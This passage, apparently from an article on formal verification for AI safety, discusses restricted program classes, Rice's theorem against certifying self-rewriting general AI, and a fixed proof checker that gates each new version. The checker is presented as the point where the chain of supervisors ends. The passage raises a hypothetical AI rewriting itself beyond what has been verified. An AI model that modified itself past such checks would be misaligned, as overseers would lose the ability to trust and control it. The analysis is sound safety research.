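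A limit on the number of steps doesn't by itself make checking practical. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 as a tractable scale, but at a billion steps per second, a single run of 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years. They also state that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. Halting isn't always necessary either, since model checking can prove that a system that runs forever never reaches a bad state.

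Engineers already use restricted classes of programs. Pérez-Acle cites Linux, which accepts certain kernel extensions only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, and the Ethereum network, which limits the computation in each transaction. However, such systems also reject some safe programs. The simple rule "contains no forbidden operation" admits 71.9% of the safe programs in tiny models with three states, but only 47.3% in those with five.

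This may matter less in practice than these percentages suggest, because a gatekeeper only has to admit enough safe programs to do the work required. If a safe program fails the check, a programmer can often rewrite it so that it passes, and an AI agent could do the same and supply a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a general AI would rewrite itself, so a proof about its current version wouldn't cover later ones. He considers fixed rules that turn each version of a system into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to show that, for a broad class of these rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rule preserves safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor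 of its own.

However, the theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and developers can choose a rule that never does. For example, the system could install a new version only if a sound checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe, every later one is too, however much its behaviour changes. The checker can be a small fixed program, like the core of Rocq that checked Claude's proofs, so the chain of supervisors ends with the checker.

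Such a system would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe. Replacing the checker would also be a problem, because Gödel proved that a consistent set of proof rules that covers arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The checker could accept a proof that a new checker applies the same rules, but not a proof that those rules never lead to a false conclusion. Developers would have to keep the checker's rules fixed or find their own reasons to trust stronger ones.
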